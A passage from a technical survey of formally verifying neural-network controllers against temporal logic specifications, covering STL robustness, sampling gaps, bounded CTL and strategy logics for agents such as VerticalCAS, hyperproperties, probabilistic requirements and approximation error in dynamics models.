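The rules can also understate how much error a path tolerates. Fainekos and Pappas give the example of a signal that is always 0 and must stay in (−1, 2) or (−2, 1). The nearest edge of each interval is at distance 1 from the signal, so the rules give 1. But the two intervals together cover (−2, 2), so the signal could move by almost 2 and still meet the requirement. The rules give the exact tolerance for formulas that are true and contain only "and", "always" and atoms or their negations.

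### Searching with the number

A search program can use robustness to measure whether it is getting closer to a violation, which it can't do with a yes/no answer. Suppose the small system must reach |x| ≤ 0.2 within four steps, and a test generator begins at x = 0.8. With no disturbance, the robustness is 0.15. With a disturbance of 0.05 at every step it drops to about 0.06, and with 0.1 it is −0.04, which is a violation. The generator can tell from the first drop that it should increase the disturbance, while a yes/no test would have returned "true" for both of the first two runs.

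The rules for computing robustness apply equally well to formulas over discrete steps, so robustness is not limited to STL. The MILP searches for bounded formulas already use it with the sign reversed, as the margin s by which a path misses its target.

With robustness, a few simulations can prove a formula for infinitely many paths. Fainekos and Pappas point out that if a simulated path has robustness above δ, every path that stays within δ of it also satisfies the formula. For the earlier formula, |x| ≤ 0.4 within four steps, simulating the small system without disturbance from −0.7, 0 and 0.7 gives robustness 0.356, 0.4 and 0.356. Each step halves the distance between two paths and the disturbance adds at most 0.1, so a path that starts within 0.35 of a simulated one stays within 0.35 of it. Since all three robustness values exceed 0.35, the simulations prove the formula for every start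 in [−1, 1] and every disturbance.

This argument relies on a proven bound on how far paths drift apart. The bound is easy to derive here because the loop halves every difference. For a trained policy, finding a useful bound is itself a verification problem.

Optimisers use robustness to choose a system's parameters. Beaudin, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-enabled Parameter Synthesis for Nonlinear Systems from Signal Temporal Logic*, adjust parameters by gradient descent until the worst simulated paths have positive robustness. The rules for computing robustness make this difficult, because a minimum or maximum usually depends on a single atom at a single moment and the gradient contains no information about the rest. The researchers tried smooth replacements for min and max, which at best made no difference.

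Their solution adds a small neural network to the equations of motion during training, which makes the search easier. A penalty pushes the network's weights back towards zero, and the final system doesn't contain the network. The loss function concentrates on the worst 5% of the sampled starting points, and a buffer keeps starting points that have caused violations.

They tested the method on a quadrotor, a gene network and a model of enzyme activity, with 6 to 18 parameters. The quadrotor had to stay below 1.4 metres, stay above 0.9 metres after the first second, and keep its vertical speed within 0.1 metres per second after the third second. Success depended on the initial parameters. For the gene network, only one of twelve starting choices led to a solution, even with extra training.

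Training used one-second steps, so a five-second flight had only a few samples, which could miss much of what happened between them. Beaudin and colleagues therefore checked each final system in continuous time with a reachability tool, and all three passed.

### What the number hides

When coordinates have different units, robustness compares quantities that have no common scale. Suppose a cart must stay within 1 metre of the centre and its pole within π/30 (about 0.105) radians of upright. With the pole upright and the cart at 0.5 metres, the distances to the limits are 0.5 and 0.105, so the robustness is the smaller of these, 0.105. If the cart drifts to 0.88 metres, the robustness is still 0.105. It would therefore give an optimiser no signal to bring the cart back, and a test generator would concentrate on the pole.

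If the angle is measured in degrees, the pole's limit is 6, and the cart determines the satisfaction value instead of the pole. The weakness a search finds therefore depends on whether the angle is in radians or degrees.

A remedy is to divide each coordinate by the size of error that matters for it. The theorems of Fainekos and Pappas hold for any measure of distance, so the guarantees survive. If s_j is that error for coordinate j, the robustness of an atom becomes

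(d − c·x) / √(Σ_j (c_j·s_j)²).

With errors of 0.05 metres for the cart and 0.01 radians for the pole, the cart at 0.88 metres is 2.4 times its error away from its limit, and the pole is 10.5 times its error away. The degree of satisfaction is now 2.4, the smaller of the two, because the cart is closer to its limit relative to its error.

Even with scaling, Fainekos and Pappas's robustness measures errors in value, not in time. A robot that reaches the middle of its bay exactly at the deadline can have high robustness even though it would fail if it were a second late. A path that leaves the safe region for a millisecond has the same robustness as one that stays equally far outside for an hour. Robustness also doesn't measure how likely a violation is.

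### Closing the gap between samples

Robustness can extend a result about samples to continuous time. Suppose a signal can move by at most E between consecutive samples. Fainekos and Pappas prove that a formula holds in continuous time if a slightly stricter version of it has robustness greater than E at the samples. The stricter version shortens the interval of every "eventually" by one sampling period at each end and lengthens that of every "always" by the same amount. The intervals must also be long enough to contain samples.

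For the sine signal, x ≤ 0.5 has robustness 0.5 at every whole second, but the signal moves at up to π units per second, so the theorem doesn't apply. In the cart example, the speed is at most 0.5 metres per second, but the robustness of p ≤ 9.1 at the steps is only 0.1, so the theorem again correctly gives no guarantee.

The same idea works for LTL_ℝ. If the cart's speed never exceeds 0.5 metres per second and an engineer proves □(p ≤ 8.6) at the steps, then p ≤ 9.1 holds at all times. The bound proved at the steps must be half a metre tighter than the bound for all times, but shorter steps reduce this margin.

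Roop, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) instead assume, in *Synchronous Signal Temporal Logic for Decidable Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, that signals stay constant between samples. An agent's force fits this assumption if the agent holds it constant for the whole step, but the cart's position does not. They also suggest that sampling at twice a signal's highest frequency captures everything relevant. The sine signal is a counterexample, because one sample per second is exactly twice its frequency of half a cycle per second. Three samples per cycle can miss a violation too. If they start from 0, they never exceed 0.87, so "always x ≤ 0.9" holds at the samples although the signal reaches 1. A high sampling rate can make it possible to reconstruct a signal, but the signal can still change between samples.

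Their main theorem states that, if signals are constant between samples, a formula has the same truth value at any time t in STL as at the corresponding sample in their logic. This is not always true for "until". Let x be 1 during the first second and 2 during the next, with one sample per second, and consider (x ≤ 1) U_[1,1] (x ≥ 2). The formula is true at the first sample. At t = 0.5 it is false in STL, because x would have to stay at or below 1 until t = 1.5, but it rises to 2 at t = 1. The theorem holds for formulas whose only temporal operators are "eventually" and "always" if the interval endpoints are multiples of the sampling period. The experiments use only such formulas.

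Roop and colleagues check a formula by first translating it into LTL with linear inequalities as atoms, which is essentially LTL_ℝ. They use a counter to record how many samples have passed since the requirement began, rather than unfolding an interval. They then run SPIN, a model checker for systems with finitely many states. The method always terminates because they round every value to three decimal places and keep it within a fixed range. The result is therefore exact for the rounded system but not for the original one.

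They verified a traffic light, a pedestrian crossing and a model of the human heart with 33 nodes. Each traffic light formula took about two seconds. For the crossing, SPIN took around five minutes to prove a formula but only about two seconds to find a violation. The heart formulas took 6 to 66 seconds and up to 9 gigabytes of memory, which forced a limit on the search depth. "Satisfied" in their table means SPIN found no error within that depth.

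One heart formula is also too weak to rule out dangerously fast rhythms, as it is meant to. It only requires another beat at some time between 0.6 and 1 second after each beat. A heart that beats every 0.3 seconds, or 200 times a minute, satisfies it because the second beat after each one falls in that interval. Requiring that no beat occur in the 0.6 seconds starting just after each beat ends would come closer to the intention.

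### Exact times in continuous time

Metric temporal logic (MTL) has the same time intervals as STL but uses propositions instead of numerical atoms. *The Benefits of Relaxing Punctuality*, by Alur, Feder and Henzinger, explains that MTL satisfiability is undecidable in continuous time if formulas can require exact delays, such as "exactly one second later".

One second of continuous time can contain any number of events, so a formula can use the events within one second to represent the tape of a Turing machine. For each symbol that stays the same, the formula requires a matching event exactly one second later. The next second then contains the tape after one step of the computation. Without exact delays, the formula can't specify which event matches which. This encoding doesn't work in discrete time because a second contains only a fixed number of steps.

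Alur and colleagues therefore ban single-point intervals. The resulting logic, metric interval temporal logic, can still limit delays as precisely as one likes, for instance to between 0.99 and 1.01 seconds. Satisfiability is decidable but EXPSPACE-complete, so the memory required can grow exponentially with the length of the formula. Ordinary LTL needs only polynomial memory.

The translation of ○φ into ◇_[h,h] φ uses the kind of interval that Alur and colleagues ban, but it is harmless when time consists of steps. Even in continuous time, exact delays don't always cause undecidability. *The cost of punctuality* reports that later work disproved the long-held belief that the simplest such constraint was enough to make any linear-time logic undecidable.

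These results are about timed events and do not involve equations of motion. Whether a neural agent satisfies an "always" formula is already undecidable in discrete time, so banning exact delays does not make it decidable.

### Methods that can answer "unknown"

Reachability tools avoid the sampling gap by computing a box that contains every possible state during an interval of time. Like bound propagation, the method is sound, but the box can include states that no path reaches. An atom is true throughout the interval if its half-space contains the whole box, false throughout if the two don't overlap, and "unknown" otherwise.

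Besset and colleagues carry this third value through the formula. "False and unknown" is false, because one false part makes the whole conjunction false, but "true and unknown" remains unknown. The program records which boxes caused each unknown value. If the whole formula comes out unknown, the program splits only those boxes into shorter time intervals, recomputes them more precisely and evaluates the formula again.

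They tested the method on the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard nonlinear system with two coordinates. The formula required the system to avoid one region for the next two seconds and, after visiting a second region, to reach a third between one and two seconds later. Both conditions had to hold for a full second. In a ten-second simulation, the formula's truth value was initially unknown for 4.5 of the first 7 seconds. Refinement reduced this to 0.5 seconds, and the formula was true for the other 6.5. The last 3 seconds stayed unknown because the formula's truth at any moment depends on states up to 3 seconds later.

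For one starting time, the method took 0.76 seconds. A program that refined all boxes with the same reachability tool took 4.15 seconds, and CORA, another tool, took 16.1 seconds. Besset and colleagues emphasise the 21-fold advantage over CORA, but the fivefold advantage over the program that refined all boxes is better evidence for their idea, because the comparison with CORA also reflects differences between the tools.

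Refinement cannot remove every "unknown". If some paths satisfy a formula and others violate it, using smaller boxes will never make the formula true for all paths or false for all paths. The system then fails the formula, but the method may never report the failure.

As with bound propagation, an "or" can remain unknown even when it is true on every path. For example, if a box contains both positive and negative values of x, "x ≤ 0 or x > 0" is unknown.

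Besset and colleagues also describe a four-valued logic by Lercher and Althoff (2024). It distinguishes answers that are unknown because the computation hasn't gone far enough in time from those that are unknown because the reachable states include both possibilities. In the first case the program computes further ahead, and in the second it needs smaller boxes. This incremental approach computes only as much of the future as the formula requires, and Beaudin and colleagues used it for their final checks.

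### Neural networks in these methods

None of the systems verified by Roop et al., Besset et al. or Beaudin et al. has a neural controller. Beaudin et al. use their network only during training.

Choi, Pant and colleagues (2026), in *Signal Temporal Logic Evaluation and Synthesis Using Deep Reachability Analysis*, use a neural network to estimate which states a task can be completed from. Suppose a robot must visit A and B within a minute. From some states it can reach either one in time but not both, so intersecting the set of states that can reach A with the set that can reach B would include states where the task is impossible. Their method instead considers every order of the visits, working backwards from the last. N targets have N! orders, which require a lot of computation, so they train the network to approximate the result. A penalty discourages the network from classifying an impossible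 task as possible, but doesn't rule out this error. Conventional planning methods then choose the robot's actions.

Rousseas and Dimarogonas (2026), in *An Operator-based approach to STL*, also ask what a suitable controller could achieve. They start from a function that shows whether the system can reach a region in a given time, and shift and extend it to match the intervals in a formula. They prove necessary and sufficient conditions for satisfying formulas with several levels of nesting, which earlier methods of this kind mostly couldn't handle.

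A trained agent can fail at a task that is possible, so these results do not replace checking the agent. To check a neural agent against STL, a reachability tool would have to bound the network's action at each step and then enclose the environment's continuous motion until the next step. Errors from both calculations would accumulate in the same boxes.

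## Branching choices, strategies, several runs and probabilities

An LTL_ℝ formula sets a condition that every path must meet on its own. Some requirements don't fit this form. An engineer may want a safe outcome to remain possible, ask whether a pilot could avoid a collision, compare two runs of the same agent, or accept failures that are rare enough. Each of these needs a different extension of the logic.

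### Branching time

Computation tree logic (CTL) evaluates formulas at states instead of on paths. The possible futures of a state form a tree, which branches wherever the environment allows several next states. Each temporal operator therefore comes with an A ("on all paths") or an E ("on at least one path"). In 2020 Akintunde and colleagues defined bounded CTL for neural agents:

φ ::= α | φ ∨ φ | φ ∧ φ | EX^k φ | AX^k φ

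Here α is a strict linear inequality on the state. EX^k φ is true at a state if φ holds after k steps on at least one path from that state, and AX^k φ is true if φ holds after k steps on every such path. A system satisfies a formula if the formula is true at every initial state.

Other operators are abbreviations. AG^{≤k} means "on all paths, at every step up to k", and EF^{≤m} means "on some path, at some step up to m". Together they give

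AG^{≤k} EF^{≤m} Safe,

which means that from every state the system can reach within k steps, it can still get to a safe state within m more. Without time limits, the formula is AG EF Safe.

LTL_ℝ cannot express that something remains possible. One example is the formula EX³(x < 0), which says that x can be negative after three steps, on the system x′ = x/2 + w with w between −0.1 and 0.1. From 1, three disturbances of −0.1 lead to 0.4, 0.1 and −0.05. The same disturbances take any lower start to a lower value, so the formula holds for every start in [−1, 1]. Without the disturbance, the path from 1 is 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125, and the formula fails. But every path of the undisturbed system is also a path of the original one, so any LTL_ℝ formula that holds for the original also holds without the disturbance. Therefore, no LTL_ℝ formula is equivalent to EX³(x < 0).

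A trained policy always acts the same way in the same situation, so all the branching comes from the environment. EF Safe is therefore a weak guarantee, since it means only that some sequence of disturbances would lead to safety.

### Rewriting bounded LTL_ℝ in bounded CTL

Bounded CTL can express everything that bounded LTL_ℝ requires of all paths, provided that its atoms may be strict or non-strict. Let Aφ mean that φ holds on all paths from the current state. A method called progression rewrites Aφ one step at a time:

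1. Unfold the bounded operators and move "not" inwards, so that only inequalities, "and", "or" and "next" remain.
2. Turn φ into an "and" of clauses β ∨ ○ψ, where β contains only inequalities on the current state. If a clause has several "next" parts, merge them, since ○ψ₁ ∨ ○ψ₂ equals ○(ψ₁ ∨ ψ₂).
3. Replace each clause with β ∨ AX(Aψ) and continue with ψ.

Step 3 is correct because β has the same truth value on every path from the current state. If β is false, ○ψ must hold on all of these paths, so Aψ must hold at every next state. The horizon of ψ is one step shorter than that of φ, so the procedure ends. If the agent has memory, "state" means the pair (x, h).

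For example, (x ≤ 0) ∨ ○(x ≥ −0.1) becomes (x ≤ 0) ∨ AX(x ≥ −0.1). The merging in step 2 is essential. The formula ○(x ≤ 0) ∨ ○(x ≥ 0) is true on every path and becomes AX(x ≤ 0 ∨ x ≥ 0). Without merging, it would become AX(x ≤ 0) ∨ AX(x ≥ 0), which is false at x = 0 because the next state can have either sign.

A bounded until between plain conditions stays short, but other formulas can grow exponentially. Step 2 turns

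(p₁ ∧ ○q₁) ∨ … ∨ (pₙ ∧ ○qₙ)

into 2ⁿ clauses, one for each way of picking either pᵢ or ○qᵢ from every bracket. For n = 20, that is more than a million. A verifier that encodes the negated LTL_ℝ formula directly needs only about n binary variables for the same brackets.

Without a time limit, progression never ends, and each logic can express properties that the other cannot. LTL_ℝ cannot express AG EF Safe, for the reason above. CTL cannot express ◇□C, "eventually C for good". The obvious translation, AF AG C ("on all paths, eventually a state from which C always holds"), fails in the earlier example of a parked cart that someone may push out of its bay once. If C is Bay, ◇□C holds because the cart ends up in its bay for good on every path. But on the path where nobody ever pushes the cart, a push remains possible at every step, so AG Bay is never true and AF AG Bay is false. No other CTL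 formula expresses ◇□C either, which is a classical result.

### The cost of checking bounded CTL

Akintunde and colleagues used the floor function to prove that full CTL is undecidable for neural agents, but Hosseini and colleagues dispute the proof. For bounded CTL, the verifier negates the formula and uses a MILP solver to search for an initial state that satisfies the negation. For EX, binary variables select one of the possible next states. For AX, the rest of the formula must hold at every possible next state, so the MILP needs a separate copy of it for each one.

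The method assumes that every action has at most b possible next states. An AX^k in the negated formula can require b^k copies, or 59,049 when b = 3 and k = 10. If the only path quantifier in the original requirement is A, its negation contains only E, and the MILP grows linearly with k.

The small system violates the assumption because w can take any value in an interval. Replacing the interval with −0.1, 0 and 0.1 is safe for a proof that uses only E, since all three values are possible. A proof that uses A might miss a violation at some value in between if it checks only these three. Requirements that contain only A don't need this replacement, because w can be a continuous variable in the MILP, as it is for LTL_ℝ.

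Akintunde and colleagues prove that the problem is in coNEXPTIME, so a nondeterministic program can find any violation in exponential time. They also prove that it is PSPACE-hard, by encoding logical formulas that alternate "for every" and "there is". For instance, "for every p there is a q different from p", with p and q either 0 or 1, becomes AX EX(p < q ∨ p > q) if the environment sets p at the first step and q at the second. The exact complexity remains open. Checking only that a condition holds for k steps on all paths is coNP-complete.

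They also compare two algorithms. The monolithic one builds a single MILP and leaves all choices to the solver. The compositional one builds a separate MILP for each combination of next states. It can solve these in parallel and stop as soon as it finds a solution to one.

### Aircraft and ice

The main test was VerticalCAS, a system that advises a pilot how to avoid another aircraft. Every second it gives one of nine pieces of advice, such as "do not descend". It has nine networks, one for each possible previous piece of advice, and each has five hidden layers of 20 units. The pilot may respond with different upward or downward accelerations, which the model reduces to three options.

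In the test, the other aircraft flew level, 129 to 133 feet below the pilot's aircraft, which was descending towards it. The formula AX^k(h < −100 ∨ h > 100) requires the vertical distance h between them to be more than 100 feet after k seconds. The table gives the times for a descent of 19.5 feet per second, where the formula held for every k.

| k | Separate MILPs | In parallel | One after another | Single MILP |
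|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.6 s | 0.7 s | under 0.1 s |
| 2 | 9 | 2.9 s | 5.4 s | 4.4 s |
| 3 | 27 | 10.7 s | 26.1 s | 23.3 s |
| 4 | 81 | 39.6 s | 109.9 s | over 2 hours |
| 5 | 243 | 145.6 s | 433.5 s | over 2 hours |
| 6 | 729 | 797.4 s | 2,174 s | over 2 hours |

With a descent of 22.5 feet per second, the distance between the aircraft could shrink to 97.7 feet after three seconds. With a descent of 28.5 feet per second, they could be too close for four steps in a row. In the first case, the system advised a climb at every step, but the pilot used the weakest permitted acceleration, a quarter of gravity. According to the equations of motion, the same advice with a third of gravity would keep the aircraft at least 105 feet apart. AX³ fails here because the pilot may accelerate too weakly, even though a better response exists.

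The speed ranking of the algorithms depended on how tight the state bounds were. After a later version of the program computed tighter bounds, the single MILP became the fastest method on most of the aircraft tests, which went up to ten steps.

The later tests also included FrozenLake, in which an agent crosses a slippery three-by-three grid with two holes. The agent may slide in the direction it picks or to either side. It was a network with two hidden layers of 32 units. For every k from 1 to 10, the program proved that the agent avoids the holes for k steps and refuted the claim that it is always at the goal after k steps. From k = 6, the single MILP was much slower than the separate ones. Its bounds had to cover three possible tiles at once, so they included states in which the agent was on all three.

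No agent could have passed the second test. Whichever direction an agent picks in the starting corner, it may slide against a wall and stay where it is, so an unlucky agent can remain in the corner forever.

### What an agent could do

Alternating-time temporal logic can express that a group of agents is *able* to achieve something. In 2020, Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, in *Verifying Strategic Abilities of Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems*, defined a bounded version with two operators for a group Γ:

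- ⟪Γ⟫X^k φ: Γ can make φ true after k steps, whatever everyone else does.
- ⟦Γ⟧X^k φ: Γ cannot prevent φ from being true after k steps.

⟪Γ⟫Xφ means that the agents in Γ have a joint action that makes φ hold at the next step, whatever the others do. Over several steps, the agents choose again at each step. If Γ contains everyone, including the environment, ⟪Γ⟫X becomes EX and its dual becomes AX.

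A trained policy permits only one action in each situation, so saying what the agent "can" do adds nothing to saying what it does. Akintunde and colleagues therefore use neural networks only for perception, and ordinary program code lists the permitted actions, any of which the agent may take.

The MILP encoding resembles the one for bounded CTL. Binary variables choose the actions of one side, and the MILP contains a copy of the remaining formula for each combination of actions by the other side. As with bounded CTL, the verification problem is PSPACE-hard and in coNEXPTIME.

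Their example gives both aircraft a collision avoidance system and each pilot a choice of two accelerations. It compares

⟪own⟫X^k Safe and ⟦intruder⟧X^k Safe.

The first formula requires one pilot to have an action at each step that works whatever the other does. The second is weaker because it lets that pilot choose after learning the other's action. If safety requires one pilot to climb exactly when the other descends, a pilot who chooses second will succeed, but one who has to commit first may not.

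The task is to determine whether two aircraft that start less than 100 feet apart vertically can separate. Each of the two pilots has two options, which gives four combinations per step. The single MILP gave an answer within ten seconds for each k up to 5 from two of the four starting altitudes, but no method finished within an hour for k = 4 from the other two.

A positive answer can overstate what a pilot can do. The logic only requires that a suitable action exist for each state separately, even if two states look identical to the pilot and need opposite actions.

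### Any number of agents

All these methods work only when the number of agents is known. *Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell, 2024) removes this restriction for identical agents. It returns to bounded CTL and adds variables for agents, so that a formula can require, for example, that any two agents both be alive after k steps.

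The method assumes that each agent's next state may depend on which actions the others take, but not on how many agents take each action. A single abstract agent can then represent all the agents that the formula does not mention. Its state is the set of states those agents are in. To prove a formula about m agents that uses only the quantifier A, it is enough to check one system with exactly m agents and another with m agents plus the abstract one.

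If a formula contains only E, adding agents cannot turn it from true to false, because a new agent can copy an existing one, which leaves the set of actions unchanged. The method therefore searches for a number of agents at and above which the formula holds.

Kouvaros and colleagues tested this on a game in which a colony needs a guard. Agents start with 3 health points and can have at most 4. An agent loses 2 points by guarding and gains 1 by resting, but if nobody guards, everyone loses 3. A small network, trained in a colony of four, uses an agent's health to decide whether the agent volunteers. A volunteer may then guard or rest.

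Two agents can both survive for two steps but not for three. A colony of three or more can keep two given agents alive for every tested length, up to five steps. This follows from the rules, because when three agents take turns, each loses 2 points and regains 2 every three steps, whereas in a pair each loses 2 and regains only 1 every two steps.

The corresponding formulas with A fail after a single step, because the volunteers can all rest at once and die. Checking larger colonies directly soon became impractical, and checking a colony of six exceeded the one-hour limit at four steps.

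### Comparing two runs

If a sensor reading is slightly wrong, the agent should still behave almost as it would with the correct reading. This requirement compares two runs, so no formula about one path of the original system can express it. Computer scientists call requirements that relate several runs hyperproperties. Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, describes HyperLTL, which puts quantifiers over runs in front of an LTL formula. With inequalities as atoms, robustness to a different starting state is

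∀π ∀π′ (|x_π − x_π′| ≤ ε → □(|x_π − x_π′| ≤ δ)).

It means that any two runs π and π′ that start within ε of each other stay within δ.

For "all pairs" formulas like this one, ordinary LTL_ℝ is enough if the model contains two copies of the closed loop. Let x be the state of the first copy and y that of the second. Each path of the combined system is then a pair of paths of the original, so the requirement becomes

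|x − y| ≤ ε → □(|x − y| ≤ δ),

whose atoms are linear inequalities on the combined state (x, y).

The same construction handles sensor errors. In the small system, suppose the second copy reads y + e instead of y, where e is any number between −0.1 and 0.1, fresh at every step. It then applies the action −(y + e)/2. If both copies start at the same state and have the same disturbance w, the difference d = y − x changes to

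d′ = d/2 − e/2.

If |d| is at most 0.1, so is |d′|. The condition |x − y| ≤ 0.1 is therefore an inductive invariant, and a sensor error of at most 0.1 never shifts the state by more than 0.1. If the two runs had separate disturbances, the difference could approach 0.5, because the formula would also measure the effect of different winds.

The second copy doubles the number of binary variables, which squares the number of cases in the worst case.

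Two copies are not enough for requirements of the form "for every run there is another run". Suppose a hospital robot's route must not reveal whether it carries medicine. For every run, there has to be a run without medicine on which the robot takes the same route:

∀π ∃π′ □(¬medicine_π′ ∧ x_π = x_π′).

Requiring this of all pairs would be far too strict, because every run would have to take the same route. A violation is a run that no medicine-free run matches, and a single MILP solution cannot show that every match fails. With a time limit, the problem is still decidable for piecewise linear systems, but it needs a solver that handles "for every" and "there is" quantifiers together.

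The complexity of checking such formulas is well understood for systems with finitely many states. Finkbeiner reports that each further switch between "for every" and "there is" adds another exponential to the complexity. *The Complexity of Fragments of Second-Order HyperLTL* (Regaud and Zimmermann, 2025) lists model checking as PSPACE-complete for LTL and Tower-complete for HyperLTL. Tower-complete means that the computation required can grow like a tower of exponentials whose height increases with the formula.

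HyperLTL also compares runs at the same time step. If two robots take the same route but one starts a second late, □(x_π = x_π′) is false. According to Regaud and Zimmermann, HyperLTL cannot express requirements that allow such shifts.

### Rare failures

An "always" requirement fails whether violations are rare or frequent. Suppose the small system also has a one-in-a-million chance, at each step, of a gust with w = 2. A gust takes any state in [−1, 1] to 1.5 or higher, so □(|x| ≤ 1) fails even though gusts are rare.

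Probabilistic logics replace "on all paths" with a minimum probability. The formula

P_{≥0.99}(□^{≤k} (|x| ≤ 1))

requires the state to stay within its limits for k steps with a probability of at least 99%. Probabilistic LTL puts one such threshold around a whole LTL formula. Probabilistic CTL allows thresholds inside one another. It can require, for instance, that a robot stay with 99% probability in states from which it has a 90% chance of reaching its charger within 20 steps.

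A time limit matters even more here than in LTL_ℝ. If gusts are independent, the system survives k steps with probability (1 − 10⁻⁶)^k, which is about 84% for one hour at 50 steps per second. This probability approaches 0 as k grows, so without a time limit, P_{≥p}(□(|x| ≤ 1)) is false for every p above 0, however rare the gusts are.

Stating a requirement as a probability can also make it achievable. No FrozenLake agent can guarantee that it leaves its corner. But if the three sliding directions are equally likely, an agent that keeps trying to move down has only a 1 in 59,049 chance of staying there for ten steps.

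For LTL_ℝ, the environment model only has to give the set of possible next states, while for a probabilistic logic it also has to give a probability for each of them. Hosseini and colleagues name this as the main difference between their systems and those in research on verifying multi-agent reinforcement learning. The standard model there is a Markov decision process, which Marzari and colleagues define with finitely many states and actions and a probability for every transition. If states are real-valued, the engineer has to either provide a probability distribution over a continuous range or divide the range into cells. If nobody can give probabilities for some choices, such as a pilot's, the verifier has to find the lowest probability of success across all those choices.

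Small probabilities are hard to measure. To show with 95% confidence that a gust has a chance of at most one in a million per step, an engineer must observe about three million steps without a gust. This assumes that steps are independent, but real gusts tend to come in groups.

One violating path refutes an "always" formula, but to refute a probability bound, the verifier has to add up the probabilities of all the violating paths. The verifier can instead simulate runs and count failures, which requires only a simulator and also works for nonlinear dynamics. If 299 independent runs all succeed, the success rate is at least 99%, with 95% confidence. Showing with the same confidence that at most one run in a million fails takes about three million runs, all successful. Marzari and colleagues list rare failures over long horizons as an open problem, because worst-case methods either miss them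 or greatly overestimate them.

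## What a verified formula says about the real agent

S ⊨ φ is a statement about a mathematical model S and a formula φ. It applies to a real pendulum only if the model includes everything the pendulum can do and the formula rules out everything the engineer wants to prevent.

### Replacing the equations of motion

Pendulum, Cart Pole and Lunar Lander all involve sines and cosines, which a MILP cannot contain. For the pendulum, Akintunde and colleagues start from these equations, where θ is the angle (0 is upright), v the angular velocity and a the torque, with steps of 1/20 second:

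v′ = v + 0.75·sin θ + 0.15·a, θ′ = θ + v′/20.

A 2018 paper uses small ReLU networks trained to imitate the sine and cosine, and a 2019 paper again uses a trained network as the environment. This work leaves open how to measure the approximation error, but suggests averaging it over a sample of states. The average can be small even when the error is large at a few states, and a search for violations can end up at those states.

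In all three transitions printed in the 2018 paper's traces, the model's next velocity is too high by about 0.004 or 0.005. From θ = 0.049 and v = 0.115, the agent applies a torque of −1.54, and the model's next velocity is −0.075, while the equations give −0.079. At the following step, the model gives −0.176 and the equations give −0.181. Rounding in the printed numbers can explain at most about half of these differences.

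An upright pendulum amplifies even an error as small as 0.004. An error in velocity becomes an error in angle, and gravity then adds to the error in velocity. If the model errs by 0.004 at every step and the agent applies the same torques in both cases, the errors near the upright position grow as follows.

| Step | 1 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in velocity | 0.004 | 0.013 | 0.023 | 0.046 | 0.070 | 0.49 |
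| Error in angle | 0.0002 | 0.0012 | 0.0033 | 0.0089 | 0.015 | 0.13 |

From step 7 on, the error in angle exceeds π/500 radians (about 0.0063), the smallest threshold in the 2018 experiments. Those experiments went up to step 8. After 20 steps, the error is more than 7 degrees. Akintunde and colleagues warn that longer runs need finer approximations.

A real agent observes the true state and may correct part of the drift, so the table's estimates are pessimistic. In the small system, each step halves the state, so an error of 0.004 per step never adds up to more than 0.008.

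A counterexample is easy to check against the original equations because it is a single run that can be replayed, whereas a proof gives no such run. For the three pushes to the left that Akintunde and colleagues reported in 2019, the equations give an angle of −0.0464, which is also beyond the limit of −π/70 (about −0.0449). The violation is therefore real, provided that the network chooses the same pushes at the true states.

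### Enclosing the error

A proof carries over to the original equations if the model contains the approximation error as a disturbance. Suppose the pendulum stays within 0.2 radians of upright. In this range sin θ differs from θ by at most 0.00134, so the linear model

v′ = v + 0.75·θ + 0.15·a + w, with −0.001 ≤ w ≤ 0.001,

covers every step of the original. The definition of a closed loop already allows a set of next states, so nothing in the logic has to change. Every path of the original pendulum is now also a path of the model, and a formula that holds on all paths of the model therefore holds for the original. This works for every LTL_ℝ formula, with or without a time limit. The engineer must also prove that θ stays within 0.2 radians, or enclose the sine on further intervals.

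A refutation may not carry over to the real agent, because the violating path may depend on values of w that the sine never produces. The engineer has to replay the path to check whether the violation is real.

Hosseini and colleagues point out that piecewise linear functions can approximate nonlinear dynamics to any precision, but they give no error bound for the approximations in their experiments. Their proofs for Cart Pole, Pendulum and Lunar Lander therefore apply to the approximations, not the original dynamics. This difference matters most for formulas with "always", because even a tiny error per step can grow over an unlimited number of steps.

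Other researchers do enclose the error. *OVERT* (2021) replaces each nonlinear function with piecewise linear upper and lower bounds and passes the result to a MILP solver. *Polyhedral Enclosures* (2025) computes such bounds for each coordinate of the next state and encodes them together with the network.

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, object that MILP encodings do not scale to large networks. Their program, CLIPPER, also starts with upper and lower bounds on a grid of points, but then replaces them with one linear upper bound and one linear lower bound on each box of states. Linear bound propagation uses bounds of the same form for ReLU units, so the program can carry bounds through the network and the dynamics together, over many steps. If the bounds are too loose, it splits a box of states or fixes a ReLU unit to one of its two pieces, and examines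 the parts in parallel on a graphics processor.

### Timing, people and rounding

Even a perfect enclosure of a simulator's equations leaves out differences between the simulator and the machine, such as the timing of the agent's actions. Timing affected a result in ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition for tools that verify closed loops with neural controllers (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*).

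In one benchmark, a pendulum starts 1.0 to 1.175 radians from upright, and its angle must stay between 0 and 1 radian from 0.5 to 1 second after the start. Three tools proved this for a controller that updates its torque every 0.05 seconds. The fourth, immrax, can model only a controller that reacts continuously, and it refuted the same requirement for the same network. A proof for one kind of timing therefore doesn't cover the other.

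A verified result can also depend on assumptions about people. VerticalCAS is also one of the competition's benchmarks, but some tools cannot handle all of the pilot's possible accelerations at once, so the competition allows them to assume that the pilot always picks the middle one or always the worst. For an initial descent of 22.5 feet per second, three tools verified the system with the middle acceleration. Two of them also tried the worst and found a violation. The table entry "verified" is correct for the middle acceleration, but it doesn't cover a pilot who responds more weakly.

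Rounding in the solver is a smaller risk. Akintunde and colleagues concede that it could in theory produce invalid results, though they had not seen any. The big-M method can enlarge the effect. By default, Gurobi accepts a binary variable within 10⁻⁵ of 0 or 1, so if M is 10,000, a ReLU unit that should be off can output 0.1. Using tight values of M for each unit reduces this risk. When a simulated run breaks the specification, CORA, one of the competition tools, recomputes that run with guaranteed bounds before it reports a violation.

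### A formula that lets the pole fall

The Cart Pole experiment shows how a formula can miss its purpose even if the model is perfect. The formula that Hosseini and colleagues print has no lower bound on the angle:

□(θ ≤ ε ∧ |x| ≤ 1).

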